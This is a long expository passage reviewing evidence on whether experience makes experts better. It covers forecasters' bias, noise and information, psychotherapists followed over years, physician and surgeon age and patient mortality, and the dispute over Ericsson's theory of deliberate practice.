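A forecaster can improve by learning more, by correcting a tendency to guess too high or too low, or by making fewer random errors. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, illustrate the difference by asking for the probability that two coin tosses both land heads, which is 25% before the first toss. A forecaster who sees the first toss will say 0% after tails and 50% after heads. That variation is information, because it follows the outcome. A forecaster who mistakes a toss of an unrelated coin for the first toss will give the same two answers equally often, but their variation is noise. Someone who wrongly thinks the coin favours heads will give answers that are too high on average, which is bias.

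Always forecasting 25% here gives an average Brier score of 0.19. The forecaster who sees the first toss scores 0.125, and the one who watches the wrong coin scores 0.25. Responding to irrelevant news is therefore worse than ignoring the news.

Satopää and colleagues fitted a statistical model of these three components to the forecasts people held 30 days before each question was settled. They used only yes-or-no questions that stayed open for 180 days or less. The last three columns show how much each component lowered the Brier score, as a percentage of the less accurate group's expected score under the model.

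| Comparison | Actual Brier scores | Less noise | Less bias | More information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained and trained individuals | 0.21 and 0.19 | 6.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Trained individuals and trained teams | 0.19 and 0.14 | 8.1% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Trained teams and superforecasters | 0.14 and 0.08 | 16.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| Untrained individuals and superforecasters | 0.19 and 0.08 | 23.5% | 15.0% | 8.1% |

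About half of the superforecasters' modelled advantage over untrained individuals came from less noise, a third from less bias and a sixth from more information. Together, these account for a 47% reduction in the score, but the actual reduction was nearly 60%, so the proportions are more trustworthy than the total. The researchers designed the probability course to correct biases, but it worked almost entirely by reducing noise.

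Satopää and colleagues conclude that superforecasters owe their success more to discipline than to interpreting the news unusually well, but this may understate how much they knew. On the model's information scale, where 0 is no information and 1 is perfect foresight, untrained individuals scored 0.32 and superforecasters 0.60. The model also counts overconfidence as noise rather than bias, so when an expert habitually says 95% where 70% would be right, this systematic error looks random. Patterns the model doesn't capture can also be counted as noise.

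Noise also explains why averages do so well. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, found that simple averaging improved forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise, as the hedgehogs' results would suggest.

### Track records and credentials

The tournaments revealed large and lasting differences in skill that Tetlock could not have predicted from his experts' degrees or years of work. His first study already contained a hint of this, since people who did well on short-term questions also did well on long-term ones and on questions outside their own fields. The tournaments added a practical way to find skilled forecasters within a year, by asking many questions, settling them quickly and scoring everyone by the same rule.

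Atanasov and Himmelstein roughly ranked ways of identifying good forecasters by how well they worked. Past accuracy came first, followed in order by how closely a person's forecasts matched the group's, behaviour such as frequent updating, and scores on tests of intelligence and thinking style. Measures of expertise, including education, publications and tests of subject knowledge, came last.

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) still lists political knowledge among the main predictors of accuracy in the tournament, alongside cognitive ability and open-mindedness. But a publication list shows only that someone has studied a subject, not how well they turn that knowledge into probabilities. An employer who needs forecasts would learn more from giving candidates a hundred short forecasting questions than from reading their CVs.

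### Short-term questions with clear answers

The questions in the tournament's first two years stayed open for an average of 102 days, and each needed an answer that nobody could dispute. Much of what governments ask their advisers covers longer periods and has answers that people can dispute. Specialists could be better at judging a country's direction over a decade, even if they are no better at predicting whether its president will resign by June.

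Forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they look. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said that superforecasters predicted events about 400 days away as accurately as regular forecasters predicted events 80 days away. In his earlier studies, hardly anyone did much better than chance when forecasting five years ahead, and those who did were no better than simple extrapolation. The tournaments don't show that superforecasters can forecast a decade ahead, and his earlier results give little reason to think that specialists can.

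Slow-moving subjects may be an exception. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and generalists how likely various countries were to acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked about border changes. When he and his colleagues scored the answers in 2022, the specialists had beaten the generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. They acknowledge that the samples were small, the measures of expertise crude and the forecasters rushed. The result also depends on a few events. The specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb, and would have vanished if there had been a nuclear war.

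The need for questions with clear answers is harder to get around. A minister deciding on sanctions wants to know what they would change, but nobody can observe the same country both with and without them. Experts may be skilled at answering such questions, or at noticing which questions to ask, but this kind of tournament would not detect that skill. Ordinary experience would not reliably reveal it either, because an adviser whose prediction fails can always say that things would otherwise have been worse. Historical forecasts don't supply the missing evidence either. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that many old long-range forecasts were too imprecise to score or depended on information that is now hard to find.

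## Following the same practitioners for years: psychotherapists

Tetlock found that years of experience made no difference to his experts' accuracy, but he was comparing people with long careers to different people with short ones. Such comparisons can mislead if the people who leave a profession are better or worse at it than those who stay. Suppose a clinic hires equal numbers of therapists with recovery rates of 40%, 50% and 60%, and no therapist's rate changes with experience. If all the 40% therapists leave within five years, newcomers will average 50% and veterans 55%.

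Veterans may also get harder patients, which would hide real learning. If every therapist's recovery rate rises by five percentage points over five years, but the clinic sends its veterans patients who are ten points less likely to recover, the veterans will look five points worse than the newcomers. Many studies also measure experience by years since a degree, which leaves out the patients therapists saw as students and the number they see each week.

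Following the same therapists for years avoids most of these problems. Researchers can do this because some clinics ask every patient to complete the same questionnaire before each session, which gives each therapist a dated record of results.

### A model of change within therapists

Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues (2016), in *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?*, carried out the first large study of this kind. Its lead author, Simon Goldberg, is not the Goldberg who tested psychologists against secretaries. The study used a multilevel model, which groups patients by therapist:

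improvement = a + b × t + u + v × t + e

Here t is the number of years since the therapist's first patient in the data, a is the average improvement among therapists' first patients, and b is how much that improvement changes per year on average. For each therapist, u is how much better or worse than average their patients do from the start, and v is how far their yearly change differs from b. The remainder, e, is specific to the individual patient.

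Suppose the average starting outcome, a, is 0.90 and the average yearly change, b, is −0.01. A therapist who starts 0.20 above average (u) and whose yearly change is 0.03 above average (v) starts at 1.10, gains 0.02 a year and reaches 1.20 after five years. Researchers who looked only at the fifth year would find the 1.20 but could not tell whether the therapist had improved or had always been that good.

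When therapists differ little overall, as they did in this study, the model's estimate of b partly reflects which therapists stayed, as well as how they changed. If those who stayed longest were slightly weaker from the start, b could be negative even if no therapist had declined.

### Eighteen years at a university clinic

The data came from the counselling centre of a large American university, where 170 therapists treated 6,591 patients over 18 years. Patients usually went to whichever therapist had a free slot, so veterans did not systematically receive the hardest cases. The questionnaire, the OQ-45, has 45 questions about symptoms, relationships, and work or study. Goldberg and his co-workers measured improvement by subtracting each patient's last score from the first and dividing by the standard deviation of patients' scores. The average was 0.94 standard deviations, or about 17 points,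 similar to the results of clinical trials.

That improvement shrank by 0.012 standard deviations for each year of a therapist's experience (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.021). On the questionnaire, this is about 0.2 points a year, which would add up to about 2 of the 17 points in ten years. Goldberg and colleagues equate this with one fewer successful treatment each year among 148 patients. The decline remained after they adjusted for patients' initial distress, length of treatment, caseload, and therapists' age and previous experience.

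The study is stronger evidence that therapists did not improve than that they got worse. Beginners had close supervision and light caseloads, and may have lost both as they became senior, which would lower their results even if their skill was growing. The slight decline could also be partly due to which therapists stayed. Separate calculations for each therapist avoid that problem and also suggested a decline, but they were very noisy. Half the therapists had fewer than three years of data, so the study is weaker evidence about whole careers.

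Among the 170 therapists, 67 (39%) had results that rose over time. Half of all therapists would show a rise by luck if nobody's skill ever changed, so 39% is a poor estimate of how many learn from experience. The model gives a better estimate because it separates true differences in yearly change from noise. The estimated standard deviation of these true differences is about 0.017. If they follow a bell curve, about 24% of therapists truly improve, and fewer than one in 100 improves by more than 0.03 a year.

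Therapists did get slightly better at keeping patients. The odds that a patient would leave after one or two sessions fell by about 2% for each year of experience. If 20% of a new therapist's patients leave that early, about 17% will do so ten years later. The original article described the coding of this result backwards, which implied that more experienced therapists lost more patients. *Correction to Goldberg et al. (2016)* (2023) fixed the description and left the findings unchanged.

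*Does practice really make perfect?* (Germer, Weyrich and colleagues, 2022) repeated the study with 241 therapists and 3,432 patients at a German university outpatient clinic. It found largely no association between experience, measured in time or in patients, and symptoms, recovery or early departures. This replicated the earlier finding that therapists did not improve with experience, but not the findings that their results declined and that they retained more patients. Preliminary evidence suggested that experienced therapists needed fewer sessions for the same results. If so, experience makes therapy cheaper but not more effective, and a study that measures only the final outcome will miss the benefit.

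### Strong and weak therapists

The therapist effect is the share of the variance in patients' outcomes that depends on which therapist they saw. *A systematic review of therapist effects* (2018) found a weighted average of 5%, with individual studies ranging from 0.2% to 29%.

Most of the other 95% comes from differences between patients, which nobody can choose. In *The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors*, Saxon, Firth and Barkham (2016) studied 61 therapists who treated 4,034 patients with depression in an English city. They found a therapist effect of 5.8% after allowing for differences between patients, then identified the therapists whose results were significantly above or below average. Patients counted as recovered if their depression score fell by more than measurement error could explain and ended below the clinical threshold.

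| Therapists | Number | Average fall in depression score (0–27 scale) | Recovery rate | Rate implied by a 5.8% effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below average | 10 | 4.2 | 26% | 31% |
| Average | 43 | 6.8 | 46% | 46% |
| Above average | 8 | 9.9 | 64% | 61% |

The last column is a calculation that assumes therapists' skill follows a bell curve. The gap the researchers observed is somewhat wider, probably because they sorted therapists by the same results they then reported, so the top group includes some lucky therapists and the bottom group some unlucky ones. Even on the more cautious figures, a patient of one of the strongest therapists is about twice as likely to recover as a patient of one of the weakest.

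The choice of therapist matters most for the most distressed patients. Saxon and Barkham (2012), in *Patterns of therapist variability*, studied 119 British therapists and 10,786 patients, and found that the share of variation in outcomes attributable to the therapist rose from 1% to 10% as patients' initial distress increased. If average therapists had treated the 19 weakest therapists' patients, an estimated 265 more people would have recovered.

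This may help explain why the effect was only about 1% at Goldberg's counselling centre, where severe mental illness was rare. University counselling services averaged 2.4% in the 2018 review. Standardised treatment also seems to reduce the differences between therapists. *Differential between-therapist effects in more versus less standardized therapies for depression* reports that therapists accounted for 16% of the variance in clinicians' ratings for psychodynamic therapy, which leaves much to their judgment, but 2% for cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which follows a more fixed programme. *Therapist effects in internet-delivered cognitive behavior therapy for anxiety and depression* (Feliciano, Staples and colleagues, 2026) reports that therapists explained about 1.5% of the variance in symptom change among 8,145 clients who received CBT over the internet.

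The best evidence that experience makes little difference to therapists' results thus comes from a clinic where those results varied little between therapists, and the widest variation was found elsewhere. But some researchers have looked for both patterns in the same group of therapists. Goldberg and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Brown and others in which previous experience did not explain why some therapists in American managed care were highly effective and others were not. In *The role of deliberate practice*, Chow and Miller (2015) also found that years of experience did not predict results among 17 therapists, though a modest relation could easily go undetected in so small a group.

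A therapist's recovery rate helps someone choose a therapist only if it is based on enough patients. With a therapist effect of 5%, one patient's outcome measures the therapist's skill with a reliability of 0.05, about the same as one year of returns for a fund manager. Averaging the outcomes of 76 patients raises the reliability to 0.8. A busy therapist can see that many patients in a year or two, whereas a fund manager would need most of a lifetime to build an equally reliable record.

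### Training and self-assessment

Psychotherapists have long worried about the value of their training. In a 1979 experiment by Strupp and Hadley, college professors with no training in therapy, chosen for their ability to form understanding relationships, treated distressed students. On average, these students improved as much as those treated by experienced psychotherapists. The experiment was small and the professors were hand-picked, so it doesn't show that any caring layperson would do as well, or that untrained people could treat severe illness.

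Later comparisons are mixed. In a 1995 meta-analysis, Stein and Lambert found that therapists with more training had modestly better results and fewer drop-outs, but most larger studies since then have found no advantage for experienced clinicians over trainees. Miller, Hubble and Chow (2018), in *The Question of Expertise in Psychotherapy*, conclude that "degreed professionals perform no better than students", which fits the later studies but not the 1995 review. They also describe a study of 175 therapists and 23 supervisors in which the choice of supervisor made no significant difference to clients' results. All of these studies compared different people, so they have the weaknesses that led Goldberg and his colleagues to follow the same therapists.

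*Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* found no association between ratings of how competently therapists delivered CBT and how their patients fared. Some therapists do get better results than others, but the qualities that raters look for may not be the reason. Supervisors may therefore struggle to recognise good therapy when they see it, which would limit how much they can help.

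Therapists are poor judges of their own results too. In a 2012 survey by Walfish and others, the average mental health professional rated their own skill at about the 80th percentile, and none rated themselves below average. Orlinsky and Rønnestad surveyed more than 4,000 therapists over 20 years and found that most felt they were still developing. Those with at least 15 years in practice were more likely than their juniors to feel effective and less likely to find the work distressing. They may well have become calmer and more confident, but Goldberg's data suggest that this is poor evidence of better results. But in a recent survey of 176 therapists, described by the psychologist Daryl Chow, over a third doubted or were unsure that more experience leads to better outcomes.

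### Feedback and practice

The therapists in Goldberg's study could see their patients' scores at any time and use them as they wished, so access to outcome data did not by itself produce improvement. Therapists at the Calgary Counselling Centre in Canada got much more help. According to the Society of Clinical Psychology's *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?*, an account by three of the researchers, supervisors routinely reviewed clients' results with each therapist. Every two weeks, an outside consultant met the staff to discuss clients who were not progressing and skills therapists could practise.

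Client outcomes for the centre's 153 therapists improved by about 0.035 standard deviations a year over seven years. This gain was almost three times as large as the decline at the American university. By the estimate above, fewer than one in 100 therapists there was improving that fast. Individual therapists at the centre improved, so the gain did not come only from hiring better ones.

However, the study had no control group. The centre's clients may have changed over the seven years in ways the questionnaires did not record, and the two clinics differed in much more than their use of feedback. The researchers call it a single case study. It shows that therapists' results can improve over time, but not that the reviews and practice caused the improvement.

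James, Saxon and Barkham (2024), in *Transforming the effectiveness and equity of a psychological therapy service*, followed 35 therapists and counsellors through three 18-month periods at an English service with poor results. In the second period, managers introduced weekly one-to-one supervision focused on patients' progress. In the third, small groups of therapists met monthly to rehearse specific skills.

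| | Before the changes | Weekly supervision | Practice groups added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 930 | 1,226 | 1,217 |
| Reliably improved | just under 50% | 55% | 56% |
| Average fall in depression score | 6.1 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Therapist effect | 4.9% | 4.7% | 1.8% |

This study had no control group either, and a service that attracts attention for unusually bad results will probably improve anyway. The spread narrowed in the last period, but the average result did not rise, so any gains by the weaker therapists were probably offset by losses among the stronger ones. With only 35 therapists, chance could also account for some of the change.

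Randomised trials provide stronger evidence about feedback, but mostly about its effect on current patients. Miller, Hubble and Chow report that giving therapists continuing feedback improves patients' results. A warning that a patient is getting worse can prompt the therapist to change the treatment, which helps that patient even if the therapist is no better prepared for the next one. Feedback also does little to reduce the differences between therapists' results. James and her co-workers describe a 2022 meta-analysis of six trials in which progress monitoring reduced the therapist effect from 1.1% to 0.9%.

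A 2026 study by Zumbul and Kivlighan, described by Chow, followed 45 trainees to see whether what they learned with one client carried over to others. The trainees treated 192 clients, usually for more than a year, while supervisors reviewed recordings of their sessions. Clients were less distressed when their therapist had more hours of experience (d = 0.31), but there was no sign that this benefit grew for the clients a trainee saw later. Chow concludes that the trainees learned to help particular clients without becoming better therapists in general. A simpler possibility is that clients improve during therapy whatever the trainee learns, which could explain part of the link because the trainee's hours add up over the same period.

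Miller, Hubble and Chow, who work at an organisation that promotes these methods, put more hope in deliberate practice. They define it as sustained work on specific weaknesses with a coach and immediate feedback. In Chow and Miller's study of 17 therapists, those who spent more time trying to improve their skills had better results, and the top quarter reported 2.8 times as many hours as the rest. But that top quarter was only about four people, and conscientious therapists might both practise more and treat patients better for other reasons.

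Experiments are beginning to test the idea directly. In one series, therapists watched videos of angry clients and responded as if the clients were in the room. Their responses became warmer and more empathic when they received specific feedback, but not when they only reflected on their performance. However, the researchers scored the responses and did not measure whether patients recovered, and a therapist's rated competence does not reliably predict recovery.

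In 2018, Miller, Hubble and Chow reported that several large randomised trials announced in 2013 had still not finished. *Does Practice Make Perfect?* (Lagerberg, Boswell and colleagues, 2024) reported a pilot trial of an eight-week course in which therapists practised with feedback from their peers. The course did not improve patients' ratings of how well they and their therapist worked together. A pilot trial can easily miss a small benefit, and eight weeks is short compared with the seven years in Calgary. *A systematic review of deliberate practice in psychotherapy* (2025) found some emerging evidence of benefits, but also confusion over what counts as deliberate practice. The term can cover both a course of peer role-play and years of coaching based on a therapist's own failed cases, so a poor result for one is weak evidence about the other.

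## Separating experience from age and training date: physicians

A doctor with 30 years of practice has more experience than a new doctor, is also older, and trained when medical schools taught different treatments. Following the same people for years, as Goldberg and his colleagues did with therapists, removes differences in training date, but each person still ages a year with every year of practice.

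Suppose a researcher in 2014 compares two doctors who both graduated at age 26, one in 1984 and the other in 2004. They are now 56 and 36. If the older doctor's patients do worse, the cause could be ageing, an outdated education or bad habits picked up in practice. In data from a single year, no statistical adjustment can separate experience from training date, because years since graduation equal 2014 minus the year of graduation.

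Other comparisons can partly separate experience from age and training date. Doctors who qualified late have less experience than most doctors their age. Repeating a survey after ten years shows whether doctors with 20 years of practice do better than doctors with the same experience did in the first survey. Researchers can also measure experience by patients treated instead of years in practice, since two doctors of the same age and training may have treated very different numbers of patients.

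Patients also don't choose doctors at random, so senior doctors, like senior therapists, may get the harder cases.

### Sixty-two evaluations and a changing standard

*Systematic Review* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) collected 62 evaluations of how doctors' knowledge or quality of care varied with their age or years in practice. In 32 of them (52%), older or more experienced doctors did worse on every measure, and in another 13 (21%) they did worse on some. Thirteen found no association, two found that performance rose and then fell, and only two found that older or more experienced doctors did better on any measure. The review treated age and years in practice as interchangeable, so it can't show which of them matters.

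| What researchers measured | Evaluations | Longer-practising doctors worse on some or all measures |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 12 | 12 |
| Following standards for diagnosis, screening and prevention | 24 | 15 |
| Following standards for treatment | 19 | 14 |
| Patients' health outcomes | 7 | 4 |

Most of these evaluations tested whether doctors knew or followed current recommendations, which favours the recently trained. In one survey, 72% of younger primary care doctors fully followed the American Cancer Society's advice on mammograms, compared with 49% of those over about 50. The younger doctors could have learned the advice as students, while many of the older ones had to replace what they had learned earlier. Such a test measures how well doctors keep up with change, but not skills that have changed less, such as noticing that a patient looks seriously ill. Choudhry and colleagues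 acknowledge that experienced doctors may be better at diagnosis or at handling complex cases, a possibility researchers had not rigorously tested.

Outdated knowledge can still harm patients, even if it was standard when the doctor trained. In a survey of 1,211 doctors about heart attacks, those under 40 were more likely than older doctors to know which drugs improve survival, and less likely to believe in giving lidocaine as a precaution, a practice that research had discredited.

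The seven evaluations of patients' outcomes avoid the problem of changing standards, but they give weaker support for a decline. Only three linked longer practice to higher death rates. Choudhry and colleagues considered a study of 39,007 heart attack patients the strongest of them. In that study, mortality rose by 0.5% for each year since the doctor had graduated, but the estimate is only about two standard errors from zero. Researchers who included age as a secondary variable may have left it out of their reports when it made no difference, which would inflate the share of results showing a decline.

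### Patients assigned by the work schedule

A better test needs patients who are assigned to older or younger doctors more or less by chance. *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US* (Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues, 2017) uses patients treated by hospitalists, doctors who specialise in treating people admitted to hospital. Hospitalists typically work in scheduled blocks, such as one week on and one week off, so a patient usually gets whoever is on duty. The study covered 736,537 admissions of people aged 65 or over between 2011 and 2014. Patients of older and younger hospitalists had similar characteristics, as expected if patients were assigned according to who was on duty.

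*Age and sex of surgeons and mortality of older surgical patients* (Tsugawa, Jena and colleagues, 2018) made a similar comparison for 892,187 patients who had one of 20 major operations. It included only emergency and urgent cases, in which patients and surgeons are less able to choose each other. Both studies compared doctors within the same hospital and adjusted for patients' age, illnesses and income.

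| Doctor's age | Deaths among hospitalists' patients | Deaths among surgeons' patients |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 10.8% | 6.6% |
| 40–49 | 11.1% | 6.5% |
| 50–59 | 11.3% | 6.4% |
| 60 or over | 12.1% | 6.3% |

The hospital. figures cover deaths within 30 days of admission, and the surgeons' figures cover deaths in hospital or within 30 days of the operation. If the doctor's age group caused the differences, moving 77 patients from hospitalists over 60 to hospitalists under 40 would prevent one death. The difference is much smaller for surgeons and favors the older group, so preventing one death would require moving 333 patients from the younger surgeons to the older ones.

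### Hospitalists with many patients

Among hospitalists, the link between a doctor's age and patient deaths depended on how many patients the doctor treated. For doctors with fewer than 90 admissions a year, the odds that a patient would die rose by 19% for every ten years of the doctor's age. For those with more than about 200, the estimated rise was 1%, with a confidence interval from a 1% fall to a 3% rise. Patients of these busier doctors also had the lowest death rates overall.

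Neither ageing nor training date alone explains why the busy older doctors did as well as the busy younger ones. Regular practice may keep a doctor's skills and knowledge current, or doctors whose skills are declining may take on fewer patients, either by choice or because their hospitals encourage them to. Training date probably matters too. Hospital medicine became a recognised specialty only in the 1990s, so many older hospitalists may have begun as primary care doctors and switched. If so, today's young hospitalists won't necessarily get worse as they age.

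The busy doctors provide the best evidence on whether long experience helps. A hospitalist who admits 200 patients a year will treat 4,000 in 20 years, yet the older doctors in this group had no better results than the younger ones. The study included enough patients to detect even a modest benefit. It could not rule out that experience improves doctors' judgment while ageing or an older education worsens it by a similar amount. Tsugawa and colleagues found much the same pattern when they replaced age with years since the end of training, as expected, because the two rise together.

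The first few years in practice may be different. *Practice Trends and Characteristics of US Hospitalists From 2012 to 2018* (Ryskina, Shultz and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research in which hospitalists with more years in practice had lower patient mortality. That finding fits the flat pattern among busy doctors if most of the learning happens early. Similarly, in one of the older studies in Choudhry's review, of 454 doctors in Hawaii, those with 6 to 15 years in practice gave more appropriate care than those with less or more experience.

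### Older surgeons

The lower death rates among older surgeons' patients could reflect skill gained through practice, or selection, since weaker surgeons may stop operating and move into administration or teaching. Limits on trainees' working hours may also have left younger surgeons with less practice. Tsugawa's team found no difference in patient death rates by surgeon age for planned operations, perhaps because hospitals give the most complicated planned cases to senior surgeons.

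Other research is less favourable to older surgeons. A 2022 meta-analysis, *Association between surgeon age and postoperative complications/mortality*, found mortality about 14% higher for old surgeons than for middle-aged ones, though results varied widely between studies. Its comparison of old and young surgeons was inconclusive, with a confidence interval from 7% lower mortality for old surgeons to 63% higher.

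The answer may also depend on how long researchers follow the patients. *Surgeon age in relation to patients' long-term survival after gastrectomy* covered 1,647 people who had surgery for stomach cancer. Patients of surgeons aged 55 or over were no more likely to die within 90 days than patients of surgeons aged 46 or under, but their death rate over five years was 21% higher. Older surgeons may be just as safe in the operating theatre but less up to date on how to treat the cancer. The study can't confirm this because patients weren't randomly assigned to surgeons.

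*Physician Age and Patient Outcomes* (Heybati, Jacox and colleagues, 2026), the most recent review, covers 17 observational studies of 7.3 million patients. Patients of older surgeons generally had lower mortality, but the differences in deaths around the time of the operation were inconsistent and often not significant. In nonsurgical care, patients of younger doctors had lower mortality, but only three studies examined this. Ten of the studies had a moderate risk of bias, and the other seven had a severe or critical risk. The age cut-off for an older surgeon also varied across studies, from 45 to 65. The contrast between surgeons and other doctors is therefore plausible but far from settled.

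### Skill on video

Age is only a rough guide to a surgeon's skill. Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues measured skill more directly in *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (2013). Twenty surgeons in Michigan each submitted a video of themselves performing a gastric bypass, a weight-loss operation. At least ten other surgeons rated each video from 1 to 5 without knowing who was operating. The average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8. Birkmeyer and colleagues then compared the ratings with the outcomes of 10,343 patients.

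| | Lowest-rated quarter of surgeons | Highest-rated quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with complications | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Patients who needed another operation | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Patients who died | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| Average length of operation | 137 minutes | 98 minutes |

The surgeons differed widely, and their peers could see the differences. By contrast, psychotherapists' rated competence did not predict how their patients fared. But each quarter of the group contained only five surgeons, and the death rates are based on very few deaths. Even if the higher rate had applied to all 10,343 patients, only 27 would have died.

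*Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* found that surgeons' ratings on the bypass did not predict lower complication rates in a different weight-loss operation, the sleeve gastrectomy. Surgeons rated highest on the bypass had a surgical and medical complication rate of 5.7% on the sleeve, and those rated lowest had 5.5%. The sleeve operation may be easier, so that skill matters less, or skill may be specific to a procedure. A letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, also titled *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2014), had warned that the original finding might not hold for operations with less standard techniques.

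The top-rated surgeons performed about 240 weight-loss operations a year, compared with 105 for the lowest-rated. Rizzo, Caruana and colleagues (2022), in *Do older surgeons have safer hands?*, note that studies of complex surgery often find a link between volume and results. Practice probably explains part of it, but good surgeons may also attract more referrals. High-volume surgeons may also have better hospital teams, so a surgeon who doubled their caseload might not match their results.

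### Feedback and repetition

A surgeon repeats much the same operation many times and sees some mistakes immediately, such as a cut that bleeds. Complications are also common enough to count. A surgeon who does 105 operations a year with a 14.5% complication rate will see about 15 complications, compared with five or six if they matched the best surgeons' rate. Luck typically changes the annual count by only three or four, so surgeons who compare records with colleagues can see the difference within a year.

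Hospitalists treat many different diseases, and their patients' deaths provide much less information. In *Variation in Length of Stay and Outcomes among Hospitalized Patients*, the median hospitalist had 98 admissions under Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, and 7.7% of all patients died within 30 days, which is seven or eight deaths per doctor. A hospitalist whose patients died 50% more often would see about four more deaths, but the count typically varies by two or three through chance alone. Some patients die after going home, and the doctor may never hear of those deaths.

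Surviving patients can give misleading feedback too. Robert Fletcher, one of Choudhry's co-authors and a former internist, told American Medical News (2005) that older doctors can easily feel they are doing the right thing. "Patients like you because of your experience and confidence," he said, but warned that this doesn't replace knowing the best evidence.

That evidence usually has to come from outside a doctor's own practice. A doctor who gave lidocaine to every heart attack patient could not have learned from those patients alone that it did no good, because some would have survived and some died either way. Keeping up with research may therefore matter more for these doctors than seeing more cases. HealthDay's *Greater Physician Knowledge Linked to Lower Use of Low Value Services* (2026) describes a study of 7,089 American internists, doctors who treat adults without operating, and 898,365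 of their patients. Patients whose doctor scored in the top quarter on a test of clinical knowledge were significantly less likely to receive any of 25 services that bring patients little benefit. The study measured knowledge, not years in practice, and more knowledgeable doctors may differ in other ways, such as where they work.

### Trained doctors and laypeople

Even the youngest hospitalists in Tsugawa's study were already trained doctors. American internists spend about four years in medical school and at least three more treating patients under supervision before they practise independently. The flat results for busy hospitalists therefore apply only to the years after that training and are not evidence against the training itself.

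None of these studies included laypeople, because no hospital would let them run a ward or perform bowel surgery, but doctors would far outperform them. Goldberg's secretaries could match psychologists at judging drawings because the psychologists had little useful knowledge that the secretaries lacked. Medical training, by contrast, teaches doctors to recognise a heart attack and give drugs that trials have shown to save lives. A doctor whose knowledge is 20 years out of date may not know about the newest of those drugs, but a layperson would not know which drugs to give, what dose to use, or which patients the drugs might kill.

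## Correcting for errors that hide skill: the dispute over deliberate practice

Older hospitalists with busy practices had treated thousands more patients than their younger colleagues, but their results were no better. This fits the view of the psychologist Anders Ericsson, who argued that people become excellent through a special kind of practice, not simply by doing their job. In 1993, Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer asked violinists at a music academy how much they had practised alone in each year since they took up the instrument. By age 20, the best had averaged more than 10,000 hours, the good ones about 7,800 and the least accomplished about 4,600.

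In what the three psychologists called deliberate practice, a teacher works out what a particular student needs to improve and sets a task with a clear goal. The student attempts the task alone, learns immediately what went wrong, and tries again. By this definition, a therapist who sees patients all day may do no deliberate practice.

The 1993 paper claimed that differences in practice largely account for differences in performance. *Toward a multifactorial model of expertise* (Hambrick and colleagues, 2018) says the 1993 paper also rejected "any important role for innate ability", apart from height and body size. If the 1993 paper is right, a mediocre therapist could become an excellent one with enough practice of the right kind.

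### Practice in games, music and the professions

Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, tested the claim by combining 88 studies of 11,135 people. Each study measured how much people had practised and how well they performed. Practice explained 12% of the variance in performance overall. A correction in 2018 raised this to 14% and slightly changed the figures for each field, as Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020) report in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*

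| Field | Correlations | People | Variance explained (2014) | Variance explained (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 11 | 1,291 | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 28 | 1,259 | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 60 | 2,633 | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 51 | 5,631 | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | 7 | 321 | under 1% | 1% |

The last row is very weak evidence that practice doesn't improve professional work. The average correlation for professions in 2014 was 0.05, with a margin of error of about 0.2, so practice could have explained as much as 6% of the variance. The studies covered computer programmers, military pilots, soccer referees and insurance sellers, but no clinicians, investors or political forecasters.

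The studies of professions also measured practice poorly. Three of the seven correlations came from one study of referees, which noted that most of the practice hours had little to do with making accurate calls. For pilots, the meta-analysis counted time spent flying, so its figure for professions is partly another estimate of the effect of experience. In the study of insurance sellers, sales performance correlated 0.37 with the number of cases handled and only 0.13 with accumulated deliberate practice. But successful sellers may handle more cases because they attract more clients.

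Practice explained more of the variance in performance when tasks were more predictable. It explained 24% for activities such as running, 12% for those such as fencing, and 4% for those such as handling an aircraft emergency. Predictability here means how little the situation can change while a person is acting, not how accurately anyone could forecast the outcome. A runner can rehearse almost exactly what a race will require, which a pilot can't do for every emergency.

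None of these correlations shows how much practice improves a given person. Suppose one pianist gains a point of skill for every 100 hours of practice and another gains a point for every 400. If the first stops after 1,000 hours and the second after 4,000, they will be equally good, and comparing them will suggest that practice makes no difference. Among 90 chess players in Buenos Aires, the practice needed to reach master level ranged from about 3,000 hours to more than 23,000. Hambrick and Macnamara (2019), in *More confusion about deliberate practice*, accept that practice improves performance but argue that two people with the same amount of practice often reach different levels.

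Practice may also be partly a result of talent. The psychologist Robert Sternberg pointed out that people tend to stop doing things they do badly. In a large twin study that Hambrick and colleagues describe, genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation in how much people had practised music. The violinists with the most hours of practice may therefore have been the ones who benefited most from it.

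### The argument over what counts as practice

Ericsson objected that the meta-analysis had hardly tested deliberate practice. In a commentary on a later meta-analysis of sports, Ericsson (2016) complained that it counted group activities, competitions and watching games on television as deliberate practice. Ericsson (2020), in *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, listed five requirements: a clear goal, a task the person can perform alone, immediate feedback, repetition and individual guidance from a teacher. Attending a lecture meets few of these requirements. *The meta-analyses of deliberate practice underestimate the effect size* similarly argues that many of the pooled studies did not measure individualised practice.

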